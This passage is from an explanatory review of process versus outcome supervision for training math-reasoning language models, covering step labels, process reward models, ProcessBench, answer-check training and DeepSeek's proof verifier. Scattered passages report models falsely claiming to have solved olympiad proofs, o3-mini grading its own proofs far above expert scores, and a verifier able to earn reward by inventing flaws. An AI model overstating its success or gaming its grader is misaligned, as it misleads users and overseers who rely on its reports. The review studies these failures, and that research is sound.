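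A second limitation is that the theorem assumes the step rewards add up to the total reward used in outcome supervision, but OpenAI's human labelers supplied information that isn't in that total. For example, the wrong sum in the minibus solution gets a bad label even though the final answer is right, and dividing up the outcome reward wouldn't reveal the error.

Reinforcement learning also usually collects new solutions during training, a case that Jia's team left open. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Under similar conditions on coverage, their algorithm learns from outcomes with a number of attempts that grows with the cube of the number of steps. But they also constructed a two-step task, with a reward that depends on *d* features, where learning from step rewards takes a number of attempts proportional to about *d*² and learning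 from outcomes takes exponentially many in *d*. Outcome feedback can therefore be nearly as good as step feedback or exponentially worse, depending on the task. Neither paper establishes which case competition mathematics resembles, so that has to be determined by experiment.

### Step rewards in 2026

The most direct recent comparison favors step-level rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, changing only the reward.

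| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about 130 of the 1,319 test problems. However, a program, not a PRM, calculated the step reward. It compared the calculations in each solution with those in GSM8K's human-written solution and rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. This method needs a worked solution for every training problem, which an answer check doesn't. The step reward also overlaps with the answer check, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the answer.

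Palandye and colleagues attribute the low score in the fourth row to a conflict between the two rewards. Since they report only one accuracy for each reward, ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it. The gain in answer accuracy did not come with better reasoning. On 45 test questions, they found well-formed reasoning in 22% of the solutions from the model trained only on steps and 40% from the model trained only on answers, although in their abstract they credit the step reward with more valid steps.

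Rezaei Ravari's team used a real PRM but kept it subordinate to the answer check. Their concern was the wrong solution that reads well. In one example, the policy has to maximize an expression in four positive numbers, assumes without justification that all four are equal, and answers 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4. The PRM still gave the solution 0.736. Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average PRM score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem, here 0.643, and leaves a bonus of only 0.093:

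final advantage = outcome advantage + *λ* × adjusted PRM score

where *λ* sets the weight of the bonus. Right solutions keep their full PRM score. Wrong solutions compete with one another for bonuses that average zero, so the policy can still learn from a problem on which every attempt failed.

The subtraction usefully changes the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as reducing noise while leaving the average unchanged. Giving every wrong solution the same bonus would push the policy toward wrong answers as a group, and the subtraction removes that push.

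PROGRS trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that scored 74.9% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for answer-only training that used twice as many attempts per problem. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the scores were 59.0% and 52.0%. All four scores are averages over ten random seeds, so these gains are the most carefully measured of the group. However, PROGRS also used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to grade the smaller policy, while answer-only training used no such grader. A developer training its strongest model would not have a larger model to use as the grader.

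Tu and colleagues used an even stricter rule, under which the quality of the reasoning counts only if the answer is right:

- wrong answer: reward = 0
- right answer: reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, *p* ÷ 4)

Here *p* is a language model's rating of the reasoning as a whole, from 1 to 5. When the researchers dropped the condition and simply added the two parts, 34.2% of wrong responses got a rating of 3 or more, and test accuracy fell from 45.7% to 39.1%. The test set appears to contain only 46 problems, so that drop amounts to three of them. During training, the policy also received solutions to easier parts of the same problem as hints, and these probably account for much of the method's overall gain.

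### Other subjects

Researchers have learned little since 2023 about whether OpenAI's result extends beyond mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ask whether models supervised on OpenAI's math labels can find errors in fields such as medicine and law. They built five datasets that could help answer this. The datasets contain expert notes on errors in solutions to problems in medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. But the five models they tested were general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o, so the question remains open.

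Their work does show how much harder labeling becomes in medicine. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each of 319 difficult medical questions, and on 97 of them neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key. In a separate set of arguments about surgery, two medical reviewers judged each of 2,383 sentences, and for 479 of them, about a fifth, only one reviewer saw a problem. Most competent people would agree on whether a step in algebra is correct, but a step label in medicine is often an opinion, and a PRM would learn from the disagreements as well.

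Lee and colleagues found that PRMs and ORMs nearly tied across 14 subjects, but that result concerned selection, not training. Tu and colleagues also cite research in which PRMs did not generalize consistently across domains.

### When the tax is negative

OpenAI's claim that process supervision improves performance holds for selecting solutions to competition problems, when the comparison is with another learned grader or a majority vote. In training, the result depends on where the step scores come from. The clear gains came from small models and from scores based on a prover's success, a worked solution or a larger grader. These methods reduce the work of supervising steps, but they leave out the human judgment of each step that was supposed to make process supervision safer. Training with that judgment had almost no effect on accuracy in DeepMind's experiment, and in Pan's, whether it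 raised or lowered accuracy depended on the dataset.

When a task has an answer key, human step labels are hard to justify because checking final answers against the key is exact and free. Without a key, outcome supervision would also need people or a learned grader, and step labels would again be up against the kind of alternative they outperformed in 2023. Ought and DeepMind originally recommended process supervision for such tasks, and a negative alignment tax is more plausible there than in mathematics. Showing it would take an experiment that trains a generator on such a task, with labelers who can agree on which steps are right.

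## Right answers reached by wrong steps in later models

OpenAI's safety argument assumes that models trained only on final answers reach many of their right answers through bad reasoning. Studies since 2024 confirm that models reach right answers by wrong steps, and more often on harder problems. But training on answers also seems to make sound reasoning more common, and by mid-2026 the best models could write olympiad proofs that earned full marks. Flawed reasoning now matters most on problems that have no final answer to check and need an expert to verify the argument.

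### How often right answers had flawed steps in 2024

DeepMind's raters had found faults in 3.4% to 19.8% of solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, depending on how the researchers trained the model and selected its solutions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the count to olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*. They built it to test how well graders find mistakes, but its labels also show how often the solutions contain them.

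The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each of the four sources, Zheng's team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as sound. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and any missing justification that affected the solution's validity. Even these experts hesitated over the hardest problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three people read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and a fifth reader. The team dropped solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total.

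| Problem set | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Dropping the disputed solutions may have made these shares too low. On Omni-MATH, the first three readers agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up marked as sound, but only 48% of those that ended up marked as flawed, so flawed solutions were probably dropped more often.

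The share of right answers reached by wrong steps rises with difficulty partly because fewer attempts at hard problems are sound. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easier problems, of which 80 are sound and another four reach the right answer by luck. The lucky attempts make up about 5% of its right answers. If only ten attempts are sound on harder problems and four are still lucky, that share is about 29%. It depends on how hard the problems are for the model as well as on how carefully the model reasons, so it should fall on any fixed set of problems as models improve.

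Zheng and colleagues interpreted their counts as a sign of a limitation of training on final answers. The evidence is indirect because they didn't compare training methods. None of the twelve models, including two math models that Alibaba had trained partly on answer checks, had a notably higher rate of flawed steps than the others.

Marking only the first error also suits newer models less well, because they often go back and correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a grader that allows for this. It estimates the probability *g*ₜ that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step *t*:

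*g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *a*ₜ) + (1 − *g*ₜ₋₁) × *b*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error and *b*ₜ the chance that it repairs one. After the wrong sum in the minibus solution, *g* might be 0.10. If the next line corrected the sum, with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.90, *g* would rise to 0.91. First-error marking in effect sets *b* to zero. A ProcessBench-style count could therefore exaggerate the problem in reasoning models, since a mistake the model finds and fixes doesn't make its conclusion unsound.

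Readers can also mark an error at the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become visible only in its consequences. This matters more for training on step labels than for the shares in the table, which depend only on whether a solution contains any error.

### From failed proofs to full marks

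Many olympiad problems ask for a proof instead of a final number, so a grader has to judge the reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts scored each attempt out of seven. The best models at the time matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for answers.

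The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, at 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8 and 10.3. The other seven models, including the original DeepSeek-R1, scored 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 attempts was a complete proof.

How the models failed on hard problems is more relevant here than their low scores. They mostly didn't solve the problems, so the scores alone don't show bad reasoning behind right answers. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. Their most common error was flawed logic, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also noticed patterns in a few small cases and asserted that they always held, which can earn full reward when only the answer is graded.

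Petrov and colleagues traced one fault to training on answers. Automatic checks need a clearly marked answer, so developers usually teach models to put it in a box. One USAMO problem is to find every positive integer with a certain property, and the correct answer is all even numbers. QwQ's solution reached this answer but then became muddled about the form the answer should take, and the model boxed only the number 2.

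These scores are now well out of date. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35. Good proofs have also become cheap. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline describes running eight models on the 2026 problems and having the proofs graded blind. A small DeepSeek model scored 30, one point above the gold medal cutoff, for 12 cents.

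Research mathematics is a harder test. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians graded models' answers to ten research-level questions. According to Nature, none had appeared in the models' training data. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that by June 2026 the best model could answer six or seven of them.

Such scores show that models can now produce sound arguments at olympiad level. They don't show how much of this ability comes from training on answer checks and how much from training on graded reasoning.

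Models are still less reliable than human experts at grading proofs. In Petrov's experiment, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while experts gave them 0.9. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer graders on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, made by planting errors in correct proofs. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76, higher than any of the models. But even the experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so a count of flawed proofs also depends on who grades them.

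### Does training on answers improve the reasoning?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the main evidence against the assumption behind OpenAI's argument. Training on answer checks makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but if the original and trained models each get enough attempts, the original often solves as many problems. Some researchers had concluded that the training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen's team suspected that many of the original model's extra successes were lucky.

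The usual measure, Pass@*K*, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@*K*, the chance that at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. If a model makes *G* attempts, of which *C* have the right answer and *D* have both, the estimates are

- Pass@*K* = 1 − (*G* − *C* choose *K*) ÷ (*G* choose *K*)
- CoT-Pass@*K* = 1 − (*G* − *D* choose *K*) ÷ (*G* choose *K*)

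If four of 16 attempts have the right answer and only one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%. The researchers also tracked *D* ÷ *C*, the share of right answers that had correct reasoning, which is one minus DeepMind's trace error.

An 8-billion-parameter language model from DeepSeek checked the reasoning in each solution three times. Wen's team reported results under three rules, which required approval in at least one check, in most of them, or in all three. People verified some of the judgments on difficult problems. In one such problem, the original model had to find a bound on the squared diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Its solution wrongly described the rhombus as a square and misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

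By the stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answer checks outperformed its original version on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier problems, and the model showed no improvement on a set that included many physics questions.

When Wen and colleagues then ran similar training themselves, the share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This supports part of OpenAI's premise, that answer checks can stop providing a useful signal before the reasoning is sound.

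To explain the improvement, the team proved a theorem about GRPO, the training method that compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Let *p* be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, *α* the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, *β* the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the average advantages are

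- correct reasoning: (1 − *p*) × (*α* − *β*) ÷ *σ*
- flawed reasoning: −*p* × (*α* − *β*) ÷ *σ*

If correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce right answers, *α* is larger than *β*, and training favors correct reasoning on average without anyone labeling the steps.

However, these averages don't guarantee that trace error will fall, because a lucky right answer gets exactly the same reward as a sound one. Take *p* = 0.5, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.3. Out of 100 attempts, the model produces

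| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 45 | 5 |
| Flawed reasoning | 15 | 35 |

Flawed reasoning accounts for 15 of the 60 right answers, or 25%. If training eliminated every wrong answer but left the mix of right ones unchanged, correct reasoning would rise from 50 to 75 attempts in 100, as the theorem predicts, but 25% of the right answers would still rest on flawed reasoning. Something else must therefore have produced the improvement that Wen's team measured. Training probably reinforces sound methods more often than lucky shortcuts because sound methods work on more problems.

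Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. If a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, training on answers may strengthen it, and they think human feedback may then be essential. Their choice of judge is another weakness, because a reasoning model might give higher scores to solutions written in the style of other reasoning models, which would favor the trained model. The manual checks could easily have missed such a bias, because they were mostly of the original model's flawed solutions.

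### DeepSeek's return to grading reasoning

DeepSeek abandoned process reward models while developing R1 but returned to grading reasoning before the end of 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often produced invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs as correct. They first trained a verifier model to grade proofs, then used it to train another model to write them.

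Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to write a critique of a proof and then predict the experts' score. If the experts gave *s* and the verifier predicted *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The team therefore had experts score the critiques as well, and used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. Since the meta-verifier also supplied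 these ratings, they aren't independent evidence of better critiques.

Finally, Shao and colleagues trained the generator. It writes a proof, then critiques and scores its own work. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-critique

The verifier scores the proof, and the generator's self-critiques go through the same checks as the verifier's critiques. The formula gives the following rewards when the self-critique is as good as possible.

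| Proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem therefore does better by admitting it, which should discourage the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues found.

As the generator improved, the team retrained the verifier on proofs that it found hard to grade. People labeled these proofs at first, but DeepSeek's models produced all the labels in the last two rounds. According to expert graders, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The system used a lot of computation to find these proofs, starting with 64 attempts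 at each problem and checking each attempt 64 times.

Unlike OpenAI's process reward model, DeepSeek's verifier gives one score to a whole proof and describes the mistakes in words. This avoids the difficulty of defining a single step, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs. Retraining the verifier also makes it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed set of weaknesses, but it takes extra resources, which DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1. The method shares the central idea of process supervision, because a correct conclusion gets no credit if the argument is fatally flawed. But Shao and colleagues compared their system with other companies' models, which differ in many ways, so the results don't show how much grading proofs contributed.

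### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a computer can verify reasoning without a learned grader. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a program called the kernel checks that every claim follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. If a model wrote the minibus solution in Lean, the kernel would reject the proof because 36 + 4 = 42 is false, even though the final answer is right.

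A developer can use the kernel's single pass-or-fail result as a reward. This is like an answer check, except that a proof passes only if every step is valid. Step labels therefore add little, though they may help a model learn faster from proofs that fail. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician described chatbots' arguments as usually correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". The writer refused to trust any model's proof without being able to verify it, and welcomed automated checking.

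Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Petrov and colleagues also considered formal checking too harsh on mostly correct reasoning, since one small error can cause the kernel to reject an otherwise valid proof. Ospanov and colleagues note that some systems address this by returning the checker's error messages to the model so that it can revise its work.

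Computer-checked proofs weaken OpenAI's argument in a different way from Wen's results. OpenAI wanted models to follow a process that people endorse, but a Lean proof can be correct even if it is thousands of lines long and takes a route that no person would choose or understand. Lean's kernel rejects wrong steps without anyone approving the reasoning. It also checks only the finished proof, so the model may still have reasoned badly while producing it.

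### How much of the problem remains

On problems with known answers, a larger share of a model's right answers rest on flawed steps when the problems are harder for it. In ProcessBench, flawed steps appeared in 3.5% of the models' right answers to grade-school problems and about half of their right answers to the hardest ones. The higher figure comes from 2024 models near the limit of their ability and is probably too high for current models on the same questions. Wen's training run suggests that answer checks will reduce the share further but not eliminate flawed reasoning, even on questions the model nearly always gets right.

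Flawed reasoning remains a substantial problem when the answer is not known, because a convincing wrong argument looks sound until someone checks it. In mathematics, developers can now train a grader for whole proofs or require proofs in Lean, and neither method needs human labels on individual steps. Medicine, law and policy have no equivalent of Lean's proof checker, so human judgment of the reasoning is hardest to replace in those fields.

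## What the people labeling the steps approved

OpenAI promoted process supervision in 2023 as a way to train reasoning "endorsed by humans". In the DeepMind and OpenAI datasets, people judged whether the mathematics in each step was right, by standards the researchers had set. OpenAI's labelers also rejected steps that took too long to check. Since then, many developers have replaced the labelers with programs or other models, so the name "process reward model" now also covers graders that learned from reasoning no person approved. Some of the new labels estimate whether a step will lead to the right final answer, instead of judging the step itself.

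### DeepMind's rule: find the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, the worked solution from GSM8K and a model's solution, and asked them to find the model's first major mistake. Under the instructions, a step was a major mistake if it was incorrect or if nobody could reach the right solution "without undoing that step", so a true but pointless step passed.

The team tested 91 candidates on four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. It admitted the 21 people who got at least three right. The team collected labels from more than one person for a fifth of the training problems. Four annotators agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, usually because of their own errors, so the researchers dropped their labels. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

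The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.915, though choosing annotators by their performance on the same problems inflated both figures slightly. On the right-answer solutions that the team used to measure trace error, kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that wrong-answer solutions often contain a clear-cut mistake, while errors in right-answer solutions can be subtler. The human labels were therefore less reliable on solutions that an answer check would have accepted than on those it would have rejected.

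At first the team also asked annotators to correct the faulty step. It stopped partly because some corrections followed GSM8K's solution too closely when the model had been taking a different, valid approach.

### OpenAI's rule: correct and easy to check

OpenAI's labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them toward one way of solving the problem. Before the main phase, each labeler had to grade 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Like DeepMind's test, this measured how well people applied the researchers' standard, not what kind of reasoning they would want from a model.

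The process reward model was trained on roughly 800,000 labels, which exclude labels from the test questions and from tasks that a labeler could not complete. The model therefore learned nothing from the solutions that labelers were unable to grade.

Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and OpenAI's paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor but technically valid suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but makes no progress toward the solution. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative.

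These definitions conflict. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the first but probably negative under the second, where a neutral step has to be reasonable. A sound step that leads nowhere is neutral under the second but could be positive under the first, where a positive step only has to be correct and reasonable.

The instructions that OpenAI released with the data reserved the top rating for steps that a labeler could verify in about 30 seconds, with a calculator if necessary. A labeler who needed pencil and paper was supposed to mark the step as bad, even if it was true. The table applies DeepMind's rule and the definitions in OpenAI's appendix to four short examples.

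| Step | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| True, quick to check and useful: "Three classes of 12 make 36 pupils." | Right | Positive |
| True and quick to check, but no help: "15 is an odd number." | Right | Neutral |
| True, but slow to check: "2⁶¹ − 1 is prime." | Right | Negative |
| False: "36 + 4 = 42." | Wrong | Negative |

How much each quality mattered also depends on how OpenAI used the labels. For its best result, OpenAI counted neutral steps as right. By the appendix's definitions, neutral steps meet every requirement for positive ones except making progress, so the score then estimates whether a labeler would find a step correct, reasonable and easy to check, even if it doesn't help.

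This standard goes beyond mathematics by requiring that steps be easy to check. A proof checker would accept a true step that takes a person an hour to verify, but OpenAI's labelers were told to reject it. In that limited sense, the labels did record a human preference for reasoning that a person can follow quickly.

The labelers rarely approved whole solutions. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended in a right answer, and in most of the others the labeling stopped at the first bad step. The dataset therefore contains many approved early steps, few approved endings and very little about what a model should do after a mistake. Gan and colleagues needed examples of steps that follow an error to test a grader that estimates whether a step repairs an earlier one. They found so few in public datasets that they had a language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps.

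### Labeling a step by finishing the solution

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried replacing human annotators in 2022. They trained a grader on labels from a program that compared the results of intermediate calculations. The final answers it selected were wrong 15.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the process reward model trained on human labels, a difference of about 24 test problems.

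A different kind of automatic label became much more common. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores a step by how often it leads to the right answer, using Monte Carlo estimation. A language model completes the solution from that step several times, and a program checks each completion against the known answer. If 6 of 8 completions reach the right answer, the step scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

With so few samples, the score is imprecise. If the true chance of success is 75%, the score from eight completions will be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0 about 97% of the time. More samples would reduce this noise, but the model has to write out the rest of the solution for each sample, at every step.

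A second problem, which more sampling would not fix, is that a wrong step can score as high as a correct one. The wrong sum in the minibus solution doesn't change the answer, so if the model completing the solution divides and rounds correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, the wrong step scores 0.75, just as the correct one would. A wrong step can also score well because the model corrects the mistake while completing the solution.

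Developers can train on the share of completions that succeed (a soft label) or convert it into a yes-or-no verdict (a hard label). One common rule accepts a step if at least one completion succeeds. The table applies this rule to three invented cases with eight completions each. If each completion succeeds with probability *q*, the step passes with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸.

| Step | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance that the step passes |
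|---|---|---|
| The wrong sum in the minibus solution | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| A wrong step that the model sometimes corrects | 20% | 83% |
| A right step in a very hard problem | 5% | 34% |

Under this rule, the wrong steps pass far more often than the right one. Doubling the number of completions would raise the right step's chance of passing to 56%, but it would also raise the occasionally corrected mistake's chance to 97%.

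A sampled label estimates the probability that a particular model will reach the right answer from a given point, which is also what an outcome reward model predicts. Each of the outcome reward model's labels amounts to a single sample. Math-Shepherd's labels average over more samples, so they are less noisy, but they are still outcome labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers sometimes use "process reward model" for graders that estimate eventual success, but reserves the name for graders that judge whether each step is correct.

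Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that even a person evaluating intermediate steps might judge each step on its own merits or by the result it led to. Scoring every step is therefore not enough to make supervision process-based.

Sampled labels improved accuracy enough that a developer who wanted only right answers had little reason to keep paying people to label steps. Training with Math-Shepherd's step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the same kind of grader to select among the trained model's solutions raised those figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

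### Searching for the first error

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses less computation to label steps by sampling completions. It starts near the middle of a solution. If some completions from that point reach the right answer, the search moves to the later steps, and if none do, it moves to the earlier ones. Each test halves the range, so the search can find the first error in a wrong 16-step solution with about four tests instead of 16. The method also stores the completions in a tree and can reuse them to label other paths.

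The search assumes that completions succeed before the first error and fail after it. In the minibus solution, however, completions still succeed after the wrong sum. OmegaPRM therefore finds the point from which the completing model can no longer recover, which may come later than the first false statement.

In OmegaPRM's own tests, graders trained on its labels chose right answers more often than graders trained on Math-Shepherd's labels or OpenAI's human ones. Each grader's scores weighted a vote among 64 solutions per problem. Google's Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the 500 MATH problems with OmegaPRM and 67.2% with a plain majority vote, a difference of about 11 problems. The smaller Gemma 2 27B solved 58.2% with OmegaPRM and 54.7% with a plain majority vote, a difference of about 17.

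*MM-PRM* (2025) describes search-based labeling as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale, especially for multi-step mathematics. That judgment depends on what the grader is for. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with OmegaPRM's method. It scored only 30.8 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Math-Shepherd's method scored 27.8. A model with the same size and starting point, trained on OpenAI's human labels, had scored 56.5.

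### Qwen's comparison of three kinds of label

The 56.5 figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models. In their comparison of human, model and sampled labels, the grader trained on human labels was best at finding errors and worst at selecting solutions, and the reverse was true of the one trained on sampled labels.

The definitions of the labels help explain this reversal. A sampled label predicts whether a model will reach the right answer, and selection accuracy measures how often the selected answer is right. OpenAI's labelers looked for the first mistake in a solution, which is also the task in ProcessBench.

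A language model acting as judge reads the solution and assesses each step directly, but it can miss the same kinds of errors as the model it grades. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) tested such judges on 100 logic solutions with a known first error. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the solutions. Gemini 3.1 reached 94.1% and 82.5%. Small error rates on single steps add up because, to find the first error, a judge has to be right about every step before it as well as the error itself.

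Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution for training only if the sampled labels and the model judge agreed on where it first went wrong. The two methods are likely to disagree about a flaw that doesn't affect the answer, since the judge may object to it while the completions still succeed. Filtering out the disagreements makes the remaining labels more accurate but also removes many cases where a right answer follows from a wrong step. *R-PRM* (2025) says the combination reduces noise, but still considers the shortage of good step-level data an unsolved problem.

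### Graders trained without step labels

Other developers removed the step labels altogether. Implicit process reward models, such as the one Yuan and colleagues built in 2024, learn only from whole solutions, so a person supplies only the answer key.

Jia, Fang and colleagues also train on final answers, but they require the grader to attribute errors to particular steps. They assume that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. For each step *t*, the grader predicts the probability *p*ₜ that the solution contains an error by that step. The simplest way to combine these predictions is to take the highest and train it to match whether the final answer was wrong. When the team tried this, the grader learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last step, where its input included the whole solution, and gave all earlier steps a trivial score.

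Their solution is a weighted average in which suspicious steps count more:

predicted error = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = *e*^(*p*ₜ/*α*) ÷ Σ *e*^(*p*ⱼ/*α*)

The constant *α* controls how strongly the average favors the suspicious steps. For a four-step solution with predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the highest is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.475. With *α* = 1 the formula gives 0.61, and with *α* = 0.2 it gives 0.85. Every step, including the early ones, has some influence on the result.

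This method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench with the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest score among the six outcome-based methods the team trained. It has the same weakness as answer checks, because a grader trained on the minibus solution would learn to accept the wrong sum. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say their grader still performs worse than those trained on human step labels.

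They also trained a version on part of the information in OpenAI's human labels. They marked each whole solution as right only if its steps were right, and did not tell the grader where any mistake was. With *α* = 0.2, the grader found errors almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. Of the values they tried, 0.2 worked best on the same test, so the result may slightly overstate the grader's performance. It still suggests that much of the human labels' value comes from rejecting bad reasoning, and that a good training method can recover much of the information about where the mistakes are.

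Gadetsky and colleagues gave up the answer key as well. They insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose is right and a minus sign after the first one they suppose is wrong, and ask how probable a language model finds those signs. For a first error at step *j*, the score is

log *P*(+ after step 1) + … + log *P*(+ after step *j* − 1) + log *P*(− after step *j*)

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90 to a plus sign after the four minibus steps, in order. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, while the probability that all four steps are right is about 0.21. Step 2 is therefore the most plausible place for a mistake, although nobody has checked the sum or the answer.

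To make these judgments more reliable, the team scores several solutions together, so earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a grader to choose the error positions with the highest joint scores. On ProcessBench, the trained grader averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same 14-billion-parameter model judging each solution separately. Training took about five and a half hours on eight processors.

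The method is unsupervised in that the grader gets no labels or answers. But its training solutions came from OpenAI's dataset, and OpenAI had chosen most of them using an answer key and a process reward model trained on human labels. Selecting convincing mistakes may have helped, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on unfiltered solutions.

Chi and Wang instead made the labels exact. They build a valid chain of logical deductions, change one step so that it no longer follows, and recompute everything after it. A program confirms that the altered step can't be derived from the earlier ones, and the team then translates both chains into ordinary language. In the minibus problem, they might change 40 to 42 in the second step and recompute the division, which would produce the faulty solution in the example. They would label the second step "wrong" even though the final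 answer is right.

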